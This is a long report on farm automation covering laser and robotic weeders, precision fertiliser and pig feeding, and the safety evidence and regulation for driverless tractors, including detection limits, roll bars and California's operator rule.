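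The University of Georgia tested the LaserWeeder, made by Carbon Robotics, in Vidalia onions. *Evaluation of Carbon Robotics Laser Weeder* (Tyson and Culpepper, 2026) reports that in onions grown from seed, four laser passes controlled 99% of cutleaf evening-primrose, a weed that growers there find especially troublesome. The standard herbicides controlled only 11%, and the onions from the laser plots were at least 68% heavier. In transplanted onions, the herbicides controlled 99% of the weed and the laser 95%. The researchers saw no laser damage to the crop in either system. One of the herbicides used in the seeded onions was Dacthal, which the EPA took off the market in 2024 because exposure during pregnancy can harm the unborn child.

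In trials by Rutgers and Cornell universities, the laser cut weed biomass by more than 97% compared with untreated plots, according to a Rutgers field-day summary (2026). It injured about 1% of the crop in peas and 2–3% in spinach and beets, and worked less reliably on purslane and annual grasses. Adding a residual herbicide often improved weed control and let the machine travel faster, because it had fewer weeds to target.

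*Field Validation of a Laser-Based Robotic System for Autonomous Weed Control* reports a test of another laser robot on a German organic farm. The robot detected 85% of the weeds in carrots and 88% in beetroot. Its weeding success was 95% in carrots after one pass and 98% in beetroot after two. If those success rates count only the weeds it detected, the robot killed about 81% of all the weeds in the carrots and 86% in the beetroot.

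### Speed, energy and cost

A LaserWeeder at Braga Fresh, a Californian vegetable grower, covered 0.8 acres an hour in densely planted organic crops. Deere's camera-guided sprayer could in theory cover about 270 times as much ground at top speed.

The laser light itself needs little energy. Even at the highest dose in the experiment above, killing 100 weeds per square metre would take about 40 megajoules per hectare, roughly the energy in a litre of diesel. The machine uses much more, because lasers waste much of their electricity as heat and a tractor has to pull the machine slowly across the field, often several times a season. By comparison, the FD20's motor needs only half a kilowatt.

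The purchase price matters more. Rutgers' *Blast Them* puts laser weeders at about $500,000 and up. According to a Western Growers case study (2024), Braga Fresh paid $1.2 million for each machine and spread the cost over five years and 2,350 acres a year. The table compares Braga Fresh's costs with older estimates for other crops from a presentation by Anderson (2026), with all figures converted to hectares.

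| Crop and method | Cost per hectare |
|---|---|
| Soybeans, herbicide | $99 to $247 or more |
| Lettuce, hand weeding | about $346 |
| Organic spinach, hand weeding | $1,087 or more |
| Braga Fresh, laser only | $662 |
| Braga Fresh, laser plus remaining hand weeding | $1,359 |
| Braga Fresh, hand weeding only | $2,224 |

By its own figures, Braga Fresh saved about $865 per hectare with the laser, but few other farms can keep such an expensive machine as busy. A soybean grower who switched to it from herbicide would pay several times as much for weed control. The EU CAP Network gives two examples from northern Europe that suggest savings of about €800 per hectare a year compared with hand weeding, before the cost of the machine. At that rate, a machine that cost €500,000 and lasted five years would need to weed 125 hectares a year to pay for itself.

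Maritan and colleagues found a similar divide when they modelled the much cheaper FD20 on an average-sized farm in Bavaria. On an organic farm, the robot raised the annual return from €7,577 to €10,373, mainly because it cut the time hired workers spent weeding sugar beet by hand from 144 hours per hectare to 21.6. On a conventional farm that had been spraying herbicide, it turned a return of €8,663 into a loss of €2,750. The family worked more on both farms because they had to move and supervise the robot, which crossed the organic beet 13 times a season.

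### Which makers are still trading

Good results in the field have not kept every weeding-robot maker in business. *Not Every Shiny Robot Is a Solution* (Rosenblum, 2026) reports that FarmWise's weeder worked by nearly all accounts. But the company ran short of money and announced in early 2025 that it would wind down. Taylor Farms, a salad producer, bought the business that April (Taylor Farms, 2025).

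Carbon Robotics was still operating in October 2026 but had just laid off staff in several departments, in the United States and abroad (Schlosser, 2026, *Seattle ag-tech startup Carbon Robotics reduces workforce, citing economic conditions*). It did not disclose how many. Four days after that report, *Data farmers* (Schlosser, 2026) reported that Aigen, which makes solar-powered weeding robots, was taking on new crops and customers as diesel prices rose. Aigen trains its weed detector partly on computer-generated plants.

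According to *Is the crop robotics market maturing?* (Daily, 2026), the consulting firm The Mixing Bowl counted 400 crop robotics companies in 2026, 25% more than in 2024. A fifth of the companies on the 2024 list, or about 64, had left the market by 2026. A grower who buys a half-million-dollar machine therefore risks losing the maker's repairs and software updates before the machine has paid for itself.

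### How much pollution the robots prevent

On an organic farm, a weeding robot mostly replaces hand weeding, so it prevents little or no herbicide pollution. All the land in the Braga Fresh case study grew organic crops. Robots do replace herbicide in conventional vegetables, but those crops account for a small share of total herbicide use. Growing Produce values the US market for field corn herbicides at more than $5 billion a year and the Californian market for tomato herbicides at less than $20 million, which is less than 0.4% of the corn figure.

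Weeding blades disturb the soil, which can harm earthworms, cause erosion and let nutrients wash away, according to *European stakeholders’ perspectives on implementation potential of precision weed control*. A shallow hoe does less of this damage than a plough, but a robot may pass over the same ground many times. Lasers don't disturb the soil, but a pulse strong enough to kill a weed also kills insects in its path.

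Replacing herbicide also does little to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Maritan and colleagues assumed that the FD20, fitted with a small spot sprayer, would cut herbicide use on the conventional farm by 90%, but the estimated emissions per tonne of beet barely changed. Most came from nitrous oxide released by crop residues, followed by the production and use of fertiliser.

### How surplus nitrogen escapes and how models set the dose

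Most fertiliser supplies nitrogen as ammonium, nitrate or urea, and the urea soon turns into ammonium in the soil. Ammonium clings to clay, but in warm soil it becomes nitrate within weeks. Nitrate that the crop has not taken up by harvest is likely to wash out with the autumn and winter rain or escape from wet soil as gas. Leaving less of it in the ground therefore reduces both water pollution and nitrous oxide emissions.

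To decide how much fertiliser to apply, the farmer has to predict early in the season how much nitrogen the crop will need and how much the soil will supply. Both depend on future weather. A soil test measures the nitrate already there. A sensor on the tractor measures the light that leaves reflect and compares the crop with a strip that has had plenty of fertiliser. Well-fed plants absorb more red light and reflect more near-infrared. Simulation models track nitrogen through the soil day by day using local weather. Machine-learning models look for patterns in past yields, soil maps and satellite images.

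*Field robots for precision agriculture* (Comparetti, Fagiolini and colleagues, 2025) describes variable-rate application as a cycle of measuring the field, turning the data into a map of doses, and applying them. A controller on the tractor reads the tractor's position, looks up the dose for that spot and adjusts the flow from the spreader. Some systems skip the map and set the dose from the crop sensor as the tractor moves.

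### Why better prediction earns the farmer little

Suppose nitrogen raises a cereal's yield by 60N − 0.15N² kg per hectare, where N is the nitrogen applied in kilograms per hectare. Grain sells for $0.20 per kg and nitrogen costs $1.20 per kg. The profit from fertilising, in dollars per hectare, is

0.20 × (60N − 0.15N²) − 1.20N = 10.8N − 0.03N²

The return from fertiliser, meaning the value of the extra grain minus the cost of the fertiliser, is highest at 180 kg, where it is $972. A farmer who applies 18 kg less than this gives up 157 kg of grain worth $31.32 but saves $21.60 on fertiliser, for a net loss of $9.72. Applying 18 kg too much also loses $9.72. Both losses are small because the return changes little near its peak.

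A model that corrects an error of 18 kg is therefore worth at most $9.72 per hectare, before the cost of the sensors and the subscription. The loss grows with the square of the error, so correcting a 50 kg excess is worth $75. Farmers therefore have little reason to fine-tune their fertiliser use, although they have a good one to stop heavy overuse.

The last few kilograms of nitrogen do the most harm for the least grain. The last 18 kg add 157 kg of grain, which contains a little over 2 kg of nitrogen if grain is 1.5% nitrogen. Nearly 16 kg stays in the straw and soil or escapes. By the standard rule of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, about 1% of applied nitrogen turns into nitrous oxide, so those 18 kg warm the climate about as much as 77 kg of carbon dioxide. A carbon price of $100 a tonne would add $7.72 to their cost, most of what the farmer loses by leaving them out.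 A charge of $1.08 per kg of nitrogen would make 162 kg the most profitable rate. Most farmers pay neither, so they have no financial reason to apply less than 180 kg, and even a perfect model would produce that rate.

Varying the dose within a field can raise profit without reducing total fertiliser use. If the best nitrogen rate is 150 kg on one half of a field and 210 kg on the other, spreading 180 kg everywhere uses the same total but earns the farmer $27 less per hectare. Varying the dose could still reduce nitrogen losses, because less nitrogen goes where the crop can't use it.

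### What field comparisons show

The best results come from places where farmers had been applying far too much fertiliser. Shai Sela, Harold van Es and colleagues at Cornell University tested the university's simulation model, Adapt-N, in 113 trials on farms in New York and Iowa between 2011 and 2014. Its recommended rates were about 45 kg of nitrogen per hectare lower than the growers' own, a cut of about a third, with no significant loss of yield. Profit rose by about $65 per hectare, close to the $61 that correcting a 45 kg excess would earn in the worked example. The team also reported 38% lower nitrogen losses, but it simulated these rather than measuring them in water or air.

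Peter Scharf of the University of Missouri and his colleagues compared nitrogen rates set by crop sensors with farmers' own rates in 55 corn fields between 2004 and 2008. The sensors reduced nitrogen use by a modest 16 kg per hectare, while yields rose by about 110 kg per hectare. The nitrogen surplus, the amount applied beyond what the harvested grain removed, fell by about a quarter. The surplus is a better measure of pollution than the amount applied, but it is still indirect.

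Other tools for recommending nitrogen rates have performed worse. Curtis Ransom, Newell Kitchen and colleagues tested 31 of them at 49 sites across eight Midwestern states. Only ten produced recommendations that were related to the most profitable rate, and those ten explained no more than 20% of the variation in that rate between sites.

All three sets of trials are American and predate the newest machine-learning models. Oosterwijk, Chouchane and colleagues at Wageningen University observe that few studies critically assess whether precision agriculture delivers its promised benefits in practice. Direct evidence on losses is especially scarce because researchers have to sample drainage water for months and trap gas at many points in a field, whereas a combine harvester records yield automatically.

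### Feeding pigs more precisely

Much of the nitrogen in manure comes from protein that the animal didn't need. Farmers usually give a whole pen of pigs the same feed, with enough protein for the pigs that need the most, and the others excrete the excess. In Canadian trials, Ines Andretta, Candido Pomar and colleagues used feeders that identified each pig by its ear tag and mixed two feeds every day to suit its predicted needs. Estimated nitrogen excretion fell by more than a fifth, and the pigs grew just as well.

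This measure can pay for itself because protein is expensive, though the farm has to buy the feeders. It also reduces the amount of nitrogen entering the manure store, whereas satellite monitoring can only find pollution that has already escaped. The trials did not measure how much less ammonia or nitrate reached the environment.

### The modelled savings of battery-powered robots

AZoRobotics' *Autonomous Farming Robots Could Cut Costs and Emissions, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a November 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*, *Techno-economic and environmental assessment of next-generation battery-powered farming robots*. The paper's savings come from a model of the costs and emissions of growing strawberries, onions, lettuce and peanuts with a simplified 200 kg robot that does not copy any product on the market.

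One study assumed that a robot would use 50% less pesticide, fertiliser and water than conventional farming, and concluded that the robot's value depends more on reducing inputs and labour than on the machine itself. This can help designers decide what to aim for, but it can't show that robots halve fertiliser use, because the study assumed that they do. In the worked example, a farmer who cut nitrogen from 180 kg to 90 kg would lose $243 per hectare unless the robot made each kilogram far more effective.

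### The rebound argument

Efficiency can also increase the use of an input by making it cheaper to use. This rebound effect could help explain the rising totals that the HEAL Food Alliance complains of.

Within a single field, the rebound is probably small for nitrogen. If better timing made each kilogram in the worked example as effective as 1.1 kg, the farmer could get the old yield with 163.6 kg. The most profitable rate would be slightly higher, at 165.3 kg, because nitrogen would be better value. The rebound would cancel only about a tenth of the saving, because a crop can use only so much nitrogen however cheap it becomes. American corn growers have also raised yields greatly since the 1980s with little change in nitrogen per hectare.

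Rebound is more likely when farmers change what they grow. In Kansas, the economists Lisa Pfeiffer and Cynthia Lin found that more efficient irrigation equipment led farmers to pump more groundwater, because they changed their crops. In Maritan and colleagues' model, the organic farm made a smaller shift of the same kind with the FD20, expanding its sugar beet from 7.4 hectares to as many as 9 and making its rotation less varied. The conventional farm kept the same area of beet.

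Efficient machines can also prolong the use of a chemical. If a laser kills the weeds that a residual herbicide misses, the herbicide stays worth buying for longer, and Rutgers expects lasers to work alongside herbicides for now. But a laser could instead help a grower manage without herbicides, as it did in Georgia's seeded onions.

A legal limit on the total amount applied prevents rebound regardless of the technology's effect. From the late 1990s until 2016, Denmark restricted its farms to nitrogen rates at least 10% below the most profitable level. In the worked example, a 10% cut from that level costs the farmer $9.72 per hectare.

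## Do driverless machines prevent injuries or create new ones?

Tractors most often kill people by overturning, so taking the driver off the machine could save lives. But nobody has yet shown that farms using driverless machines have a lower injury rate. People still have to approach the machines to clear blockages and make repairs, and the machines rely on sensors that can miss a worker crouching among leaves. On old tractors without rollover protection, a steel bar and a seat belt would prevent most of the same deaths and cost the farmer a few hundred dollars.

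### Fewer workers or safer work

Farm injuries can fall because fewer people do the work or because the work becomes safer. Only safer work helps the people who still work on farms. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report*, an article on driverless tractors in California, argues that automation reduces injuries because it puts fewer workers in the field. That could be true even if the remaining jobs stayed as dangerous as before.

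This is largely what happened in the United States after 1990. According to *REDECA*, annual farm deaths fell from about 1,000 to fewer than 600 mainly because the workforce shrank, while the death rate stagnated.

Recent figures show the opposite case, in which deaths rose while the workforce barely changed. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Number and rate of fatal work injuries, by private industry sector* gives 417 deaths in US agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting in 2022, at a rate of 18.6 per 100,000 full-time-equivalent workers. The 2024 figures, as Construction Dive reported them, were 475 deaths and a rate of 20.9. Dividing deaths by the rate gives the size of the workforce:

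2022: 417 ÷ 18.6 × 100,000 ≈ 2.24 million

2024: 475 ÷ 20.9 × 100,000 ≈ 2.27 million

At the 2022 rate, the slightly larger workforce of 2024 would have had about 423 deaths. Growth in the workforce therefore explains about six of the 58 extra deaths, and the higher rate explains the other 52. The workforce figures are approximate because the Bureau excludes a few groups, such as workers under 16, from its rates.

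The rise may not be the start of a trend. Chance could easily produce a difference of 30 deaths between two such years, so a rise of 58 is barely large enough to suggest a real change. The rate had also been higher in 2020, at 21.5 (Hayden, Barim and colleagues, 2022, *Occupational Safety and Health with Technological Developments in Livestock Farms*). Driverless tractors can't explain these changes, since even in spring 2025 they worked only about a thousandth of American cropland.

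### Which machine deaths an empty cab prevents

Tractors killed between 146 and 176 American workers a year from 2011 to 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *146 fatal work injuries involving tractors occurred in 2018* (2020). Of the 146 who died in 2018, 96 were operating a vehicle and 25 were building, repairing or cleaning something. Thirty-one died on streets and highways, where makers such as Deere don't yet let their driverless tractors travel.

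Those numbers give a rough upper limit on the deaths driverless tractors could prevent. If all 31 road deaths were among the 96 vehicle operators, about 65 people died while operating a vehicle off the road. Replacing every tractor driver in American fields would then have prevented at most about 45% of that year's tractor deaths, before subtracting any deaths the driverless machines caused.

An older Canadian table, *Fatal work-related farm injuries, by circumstance*, breaks down 502 deaths in more detail. The right-hand column below gives the likely effect of removing the driver.

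| How the person died | Deaths | Effect of an empty cab |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle overturned | 107 | Prevents the driver's death |
| Machinery caught the person | 49 | Little, because people still clear and repair the machine |
| A machine with nobody at the controls ran the person over | 23 | None, and the hazard could grow |
| The driver ran over someone out of view | 22 | Helps only if sensors detect more than a driver would |
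| The machine ran over an extra rider | 19 | Helps if the machine has nowhere to ride |
| The tractor ran over someone who had just jump-started it | 16 | Helps if the machine can't move with a person beside it |

Sensors could do the most good for people the driver can't see. A camera behind the rear wheel, for example, covers ground hidden from the seat. Of the 22 victims in that row, 19 were 14 or younger. Thirteen of the 19 extra riders were also 14 or younger. In Iceland, nine of the ten people who died falling from tractors between 1918 and 2024 were children, according to *Child Fatalities in Tractor-Related Accidents in Rural Iceland, 1918–2024*. A robot without a seat or cab gives a child nowhere to ride, but many driverless tractors are ordinary models with added equipment and still have both.

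Entanglement is harder to prevent. Power take-off shafts killed seven people in the Icelandic record, and the shaft spins just as fast behind a driverless tractor. People are in danger when they walk up to free a jammed baler or mower while the shaft is still turning. Removing the driver does not prevent such deaths, but a driverless machine could do so by stopping the shaft whenever a person comes near.

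### Roll bars and seat belts

A roll bar, or rollover protective structure (ROPS), is a steel frame that takes the impact when a tractor overturns and preserves a space where the driver can survive. The seat belt keeps the driver inside that space. The National ROPS Rebate Program's *Rollover Facts* says the bar is 99% effective at preventing injury or death with a belt and 70% effective without one. *Adoption of Rollover Protective Structures (ROPS) on U.S. Farm Tractors by State* (Hard and Myers, 2011) cites nearly the same range from earlier studies, 71% to 99%. Of 100 drivers who would have died on unprotected tractors, the bar alone would therefore save about 70, and the belt would save another 29.

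Hard and Myers of NIOSH also compared states. In 2001 and 2004, 72% of farm tractors in Nevada had roll bars, but only 39% in Pennsylvania and 32% in Wisconsin did. States where few tractors had roll bars tended to have higher death rates from overturns. Steep land could explain part of that pattern, but it is consistent with the studies of individual overturns.

American manufacturers have fitted roll bars and seat belts to nearly all new farm tractors since 1986. Most of the later increase in protection came from farmers buying newer tractors rather than adding roll bars to old ones. But tractors can last for decades, and farmers often keep an old one for light jobs. Nearly half of the people who died in tractor incidents in 2018 were 65 or older.

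The number of US tractors without a rollover bar is uncertain. The National ROPS Rebate Program (2025), which helps farmers pay for bars, says roughly half are unprotected. *A Solution to Prevent and Minimize the Consequences of Accidents* cites an estimate of 1.6 million. But NIOSH found bars on 59% of tractors in 2006, and the share should have risen since as old machines wore out, so the figure of half is probably out of date. A new national survey would cost little compared with most research on farm robots.

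By spring 2025, the programme had fitted bars to more than 3,600 tractors. Owners reported at least 28 events in which the bar probably prevented death or permanent disability, or about one for every 130 tractors. These are the owners' judgements, and some of those people might have escaped anyway. Farmers pay an average of $391 after the rebate, but 2,411 were on the waiting list because the programme lacked stable funding.

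Orchard and vineyard tractors often have roll bars that fold so that the driver can pass under branches, as *Improving Tractor Safety* explains, but drivers leave them down. In Italy, overturns in the field accounted for about 75% of tractor deaths between 2010 and 2018, according to *Machinery Safety and Ergonomics*. In most of those overturns, the tractor either had no roll bar or had one that the driver had disabled.

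A driverless tractor therefore has its clearest safety advantage over a roll bar in orchards and vineyards, where low branches can get in the way of the bar. It also protects people who won't wear a seat belt. But Monarch, a Californian company, priced its electric tractor, which can work with or without a driver, at roughly $90,000. A farmer who keeps a 40-year-old tractor for mowing a steep bank is unlikely to spend that much to replace it, so the choice is between a $391 roll bar and no protection.

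### How a driverless machine detects a person

Most driverless field machines combine several sensors. A trained model searches camera images for people, and a pair of cameras can also estimate distance by comparing two views. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so it works in the dark. Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through dust and fog but give a much coarser picture. Many machines also have a bumper that cuts the power on contact, and software that stops them at the edge of a mapped area.

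When the system detects something in the machine's path, it slows or stops the machine and sends images to a supervisor, who decides whether the machine can carry on. Deere said in 2022 that its software took about a tenth of a second to classify every pixel in an image, but stopping takes longer because the machine also has to confirm the detection and apply the brakes.

The distance a machine needs to stop depends on its speed v, the delay t before the brakes act, and the deceleration a:

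stopping distance = vt + v² ÷ 2a

Commercial models travel at 8 to 12 miles an hour, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter. At 12 miles an hour, a tractor covers 5.4 metres a second. If its brakes act after half a second and slow it by 3 metres per second squared on dry soil, it travels 2.7 metres before braking and 4.8 metres while slowing, or 7.5 metres in total. If wet grass halves the braking force, it needs 12.3 metres. At 2 miles an hour on dry soil, it would stop in 0.6 metres.

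Under the same assumptions, a driver travelling at 12 miles an hour who took a second and a half to react would need 12.8 metres to stop on dry soil. The machine can stop more than five metres sooner, but only if it detects the person at once. A remote supervisor who took three seconds to notice someone on a screen and press stop would need about 21 metres. Supervisors are useful for deciding whether a stopped machine may start again, but they are too slow to be the main protection for someone in its path.

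The sensors also have to cover the sides of the machine. The tractor in the example takes 2.3 seconds to stop, and a person walking at normal speed covers about three metres in that time. A picker who steps out from between two vines may be outside the tractor's path when it should start braking and in front of it when it arrives. In a vineyard, leaves often block the sensors' view to the side. Slowing down near people is the simplest remedy, but it makes the work take longer.

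### Tests with leaves, dust and crouching people

Researchers have used cameras to detect people at long range on open ground for a decade. In 2016 Peter Christiansen and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark tested a system that learned what an ordinary field looked like and flagged anything unusual. It detected people 45 to 90 metres away better than a standard image-recognition model did, and people up to 30 metres away about as well. Both ranges are much longer than the stopping distance in the example.

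Detecting people is harder in orchards. Zachary Pezzementi, Trenton Tabor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center filmed people among apple and orange trees from a tractor and a pickup truck, then published a test set of 76,000 labelled images with people and 19,000 without. Some of the people were moving or in unusual postures, and leaves hid many of them. Leading detectors built for city streets did not transfer well to the orchard images. The training data for a model built mostly on upright pedestrians includes few examples of people on their hands and knees behind branches.

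Taking more pictures doesn't solve this, because a worker hidden by leaves in one image is usually still hidden a tenth of a second later. If the misses were independent, a model that missed one person in 20 in each image would almost never miss the same person in ten images in a row.

Tyson Phillips and colleagues at the University of Queensland tested lidar in clouds of fine particles and found that thin dust made little difference, but in denser clouds the laser increasingly measured the dust instead of the target behind it. A machine that treats every cloud as an obstacle will keep stopping during tillage on dry ground. Its software can discard reflections that look like dust, but it may then also discard those from a person standing in the cloud. Radar helps, although a human body reflects radio waves much more weakly than a truck does.

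Most existing farm robots can't work reliably in mud, fog, rain or extreme temperatures, according to Nleya, Ndlovu and Velempini (2026), in *Food's future*. Their judgement is about the robots' overall reliability, not only how well they detect people. Researchers at the University of California, Davis are studying collision risks and the limits of sensors, but the university's *Agricultural Robotics and New Technologies Safety* gives no results yet.

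A draft of the first international safety standard for automated farm machines used a barrel to stand in for a person. Kim Arild Steen and colleagues, also at Aarhus, trained a model that detected the barrel with 99.9% precision in row crops and 90.8% in grass, but ignored people in the same images. A machine using this detector could have met the draft's requirement and still driven into a worker. The experiment was deliberately extreme, since no manufacturer would want such a detector, but it showed that safety tests need realistic human figures.

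### Faults, restarts and working alone

With a driverless machine, workers are on the ground instead of in the seat, which protects them if it overturns but puts them within reach of the wheels. *Emerging technology in agriculture* (Lincoln and Elliott, 2023), a paper by two NIOSH researchers, lists contact with robots, distraction, and the stress of working with a machine one doesn't trust among the possible new hazards. The researchers found very few studies from 2015 to 2020 that examined workers' health and safety after a farm had adopted the technology.

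Unexpected starts are among the most serious of these hazards. Suppose a weeding robot stops because a stone has jammed its blades. A worker bends down to pull the stone out, and the supervisor, who sees a clear path on the front camera, presses resume and restarts the blades. An ordinary tractor can cause the same injury, but its driver usually knows who is behind it. The remedy is a switch on the machine that cuts its power, and a rule that only the person who turned it off may turn it on again. Factories have used that rule for decades, but it is harder to enforce in a field at night with one worker and three robots.

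The record of factory robots suggests that such accidents deserve attention. Larry Layne of NIOSH identified 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Most involved fixed robots that struck someone while moving under their own power, often during maintenance. Farm robots, by contrast, travel and usually have no fence around them, but they need at least as much maintenance because of mud, stones and crop residue.

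Injuries are more dangerous when people work alone. On remote land, hours can pass before anyone finds an injured tractor driver, as *A Solution to Prevent and Minimize the Consequences of Accidents* points out. A driverless machine could help because it alerts a supervisor when it stops, and the supervisor can look through its cameras. But the supervisor has to be watching for the worker as well as the crop, and the machine may be at the other end of the field from the worker.

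Automation can also reduce workers' rest. Driving a tractor along a straight row lets a worker sit for an hour between heavier jobs. If a machine does the driving, the farm may fill that hour with lifting or repairs. Lincoln and Elliott warn that losing quiet periods can cause mental fatigue and distraction. A robot that carries fruit to the end of the row can spare pickers' backs, but they lose the walk during which their arms recovered.

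Lincoln and Elliott suggest choosing which tasks to automate by how dangerous they are. They give the example of work inside grain bins, and cite 21 US deaths in confined spaces on farms in 2021. If a robot broke up crusted grain, workers would not have to climb in to do it. Most driverless machines on sale do fieldwork instead, where the savings on labour are greatest.

### Three decades of milking robots

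Dairy farms have the longest experience of working beside robots. The first commercial milking robot went into service in the Netherlands in 1992. The cow walks into a stall for feed, and an arm locates the teats, cleans them and attaches the cups. In a conventional parlour, a worker lifts the cups and reaches for the udder hundreds of times a day, within range of a kick.

The best evidence on strain comes from Finland. In 2016, Janne Karttunen, Risto Rautiainen and Christina Lunner-Kolstrup published a survey with 228 responses from farmers who had switched from conventional milking to robots. Most reported less strain on muscles and joints and thought their risk of injury had fallen. They also said some jobs were still hard or dangerous. Training young cows to use the robot meant working close to nervous animals, and cleaning the robot and carrying away rejected milk were physically demanding.

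Only about a quarter of the farmers surveyed responded, and people who have spent heavily on a robot may be inclined to praise it. The researchers asked what farmers believed about their risk and did not compare injury records. The result for strain is still fairly convincing, because people can judge whether their shoulders hurt less, but farmers can't as easily judge whether rare events such as crushing injuries have become less frequent.

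Hayden and colleagues, also at NIOSH, found little evidence to settle the question. They reviewed 80 articles on livestock technology published between 2015 and 2020, most of them about dairying. Only two had measured workers' exposures, both to substances in the air. One found less cow-hair allergen in the living quarters of 12 farms with milking robots than in those of eight farms without them. In the other, a study of only seven farms, workers inhaled 42% less endotoxin (a bacterial substance that inflames the lungs) with semi-automatic feeding than with manual feeding.

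The review also shows how robots change the work people do. In a survey of 214 farms with milking robots, the average number of employees looking after a herd of a given size fell from 2.5 to 2.0. If each worker's risk stayed the same, that would cut injuries by 20%. But workers have to fetch the cows that won't go to the robot, which were about 8% of the cows each day on one group of 41 farms and nearly 15% on another group of 43. Fetching a reluctant or lame cow means walking among loose animals, which may be riskier than standing in a parlour pit behind a rail.

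Robots replace some physical strain with mental strain. Norwegian farmers told an interviewer that flexibility was the robot's greatest advantage, but that they never felt off duty because its alarm could wake them at night. Their farms were also about two and a half times the average size, because the robots had led them to expand. A farmer who uses the saved hours to keep more cows may have as much contact with cattle as before.

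Milking robots seem to have reduced a common complaint from repetitive work, which is a hopeful precedent for automating similar tasks. They are a weaker guide to the safety of driverless tractors, because a milking robot stands still behind a barrier and the same few people work beside it every day. A driverless tractor weighs several tonnes and may operate near seasonal workers who have never seen one before.

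### International standards and European law

The main international standard for these machines is ISO 18497, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2018. A four-part version replaced it in 2024, covering general design, obstacle protection systems, the zones in which a machine may work by itself, and how to test that the protection works. The standard is voluntary unless a law or a buyer requires it. Engineers can use it as a shared method, but regulators can't use it to determine how often a particular tractor will fail to detect a person in a particular orchard.

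European law is due to become firmer on 20 January 2027, when the EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive. Under the new regulation, a mobile machine that works by itself must either stay in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. A supervisor must be able to stop the machine remotely and get information about its condition.

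Manufacturers can certify many machines themselves, but an outside body must assess those whose safety functions depend on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a person detector that stopped learning before the machine went on sale. The regulation largely excludes tractors, which have their own approval law, so it most directly affects purpose-built field robots.

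### California's operator rule

In the United States, the sharpest dispute is over a California workplace safety rule that requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to have "an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Regulators wrote it in the 1970s to prevent overturns and to stop drivers from jumping off moving tractors, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*. They were responding to deaths like those in the Canadian table in which a tractor with nobody at the controls ran someone over.

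The code has a narrow exception, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The operator may stand elsewhere on the vehicle if it travels no faster than 2 miles an hour, the controls are within 10 feet and easy to reach, and the operator can see the path and anyone nearby.

Industry has tried twice to change the rule. In May 2019, California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board denied a petition from the Association of Equipment Manufacturers. Two years later, the enforcement agency, Cal/OSHA, gave two employers in northern California an experimental exemption to run Monarch's tractor for up to five years, according to a staff evaluation by the board. Monarch then petitioned for a general change in December 2021, which the board refused by four votes to three in June 2022 (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). According to the board's decision, Cal/OSHA had recommended the refusal, arguing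 that the code clearly requires an operator at the controls, even though it doesn't mention self-driving tractors.

The board said it would follow the results of Monarch's exemption. But Monarch gave notice in November 2025 that it was laying off 97 workers, and the exemption was due to run out in August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

In 2024, Cal/OSHA clarified that driverless machines may work in Californian fields if no workers are in the danger zone, according to Agri-Pulse. At Bonterra Organic Estates, six robots from the Norwegian company Saga Robotics treat 200 acres of vines for mildew with ultraviolet light at night. Each weighs about 900 pounds, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor with a sprayer. Angela Godwin, the county's agricultural commissioner, told The Mendocino Voice that such night work fits the rule for empty fields, but Cal/OSHA had not confirmed her reading.

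An advisory committee of manufacturers, growers, unions and researchers met three times, the last in August 2025. Staff then set out four options:

1. Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people.
2. Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
3. Require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before sale, with prompt reporting of accidents and near misses.
4. Make no new rule for now.

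Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau objected that similar machines already work without riders in the state's parks and on its roadsides. Michael Miiller of the winegrape growers' association said that approvals would overwhelm the agency and that international standards already guide the machines' design. On the other side, Rob Carrion of the Operating Engineers union wanted more information on incidents and near misses before the board decided. Shutske, the safety specialist from Wisconsin, recommended combining design standards, automatic recording of near misses, marked zones, warnings to workers, and a final performance test for models that will work near people.

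Physics supports the first option, because stopping distance rises faster than speed and a light robot does less damage if it fails to stop. But this option excludes the heavy tractors whose drivers die in overturns, so it would give up the largest benefit to avoid the largest new risk. Shutske's approach could eventually allow both light robots and heavy tractors, but it would require the regulator to do much more.

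Miiller also said that labour unions wanted data from Californian farms, but that the law stops anyone from collecting it because growers can't run the machines around workers. He is right that hours of operation in empty fields reveal little about how a machine behaves near people. Yet other states have no such ban, and a manufacturer could record encounters with workers there. Fields in Florida or Washington differ from those in Salinas, but detecting a worker crouching behind a leaf with a camera is much the same problem in all of them. A manufacturer could also apply for an experimental exemption in California, as Agtonomy, which makes software for driverless tractors, did in January 2025.

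By the end of August 2026, the board had not published a draft rule or opened a public comment period, and the subject had not been on any of its agendas that year. The operator requirement was therefore still in effect.

### What a short list of accidents can show

California's committee found almost no hard data on injuries from driverless tractors, either in the state or abroad. Agri-Pulse attributes this largely to accident forms that don't distinguish driverless tractors from ordinary ones. The official totals could therefore include a death involving a driverless tractor without anyone knowing. For now, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that the machines are safe.

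A clean safety record has to be long to show much, even for non-fatal injuries. US agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting recorded 4.6 such injuries for every 100 full-time workers in 2020, or one for about every 43,500 hours worked. A statistical rule of thumb is that after a run with no events, the true rate is probably no higher than three divided by the hours observed. A trial of 1,300 hours without an injury could therefore rule out only rates above about 100 times the ordinary one. To show that driverless machines injure people no more often than ordinary farm work does, a manufacturer would need about 130,000 hours without an injury. The industry passed that many hours of use some time ago, but it lacks a reliable record of who got hurt. Deaths are far rarer, so the same test for them would take about 29 million hours without one, or 29,000 machines each working 1,000 hours.

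## Devices designed first to protect workers

Engineers have built a few farm devices mainly to protect workers, including patches that warn of overheating, robots that break up crusted grain in storage bins, and exoskeletons that support the back. Robots that carry trays for pickers can also spare workers some strain, although growers buy them to raise output. All of these have worked at least partly in tests or on farms, but researchers have not yet shown that any of them reduces injuries or illness in farm work. There is much stronger evidence that water, shade and compulsory rest prevent heat illness.

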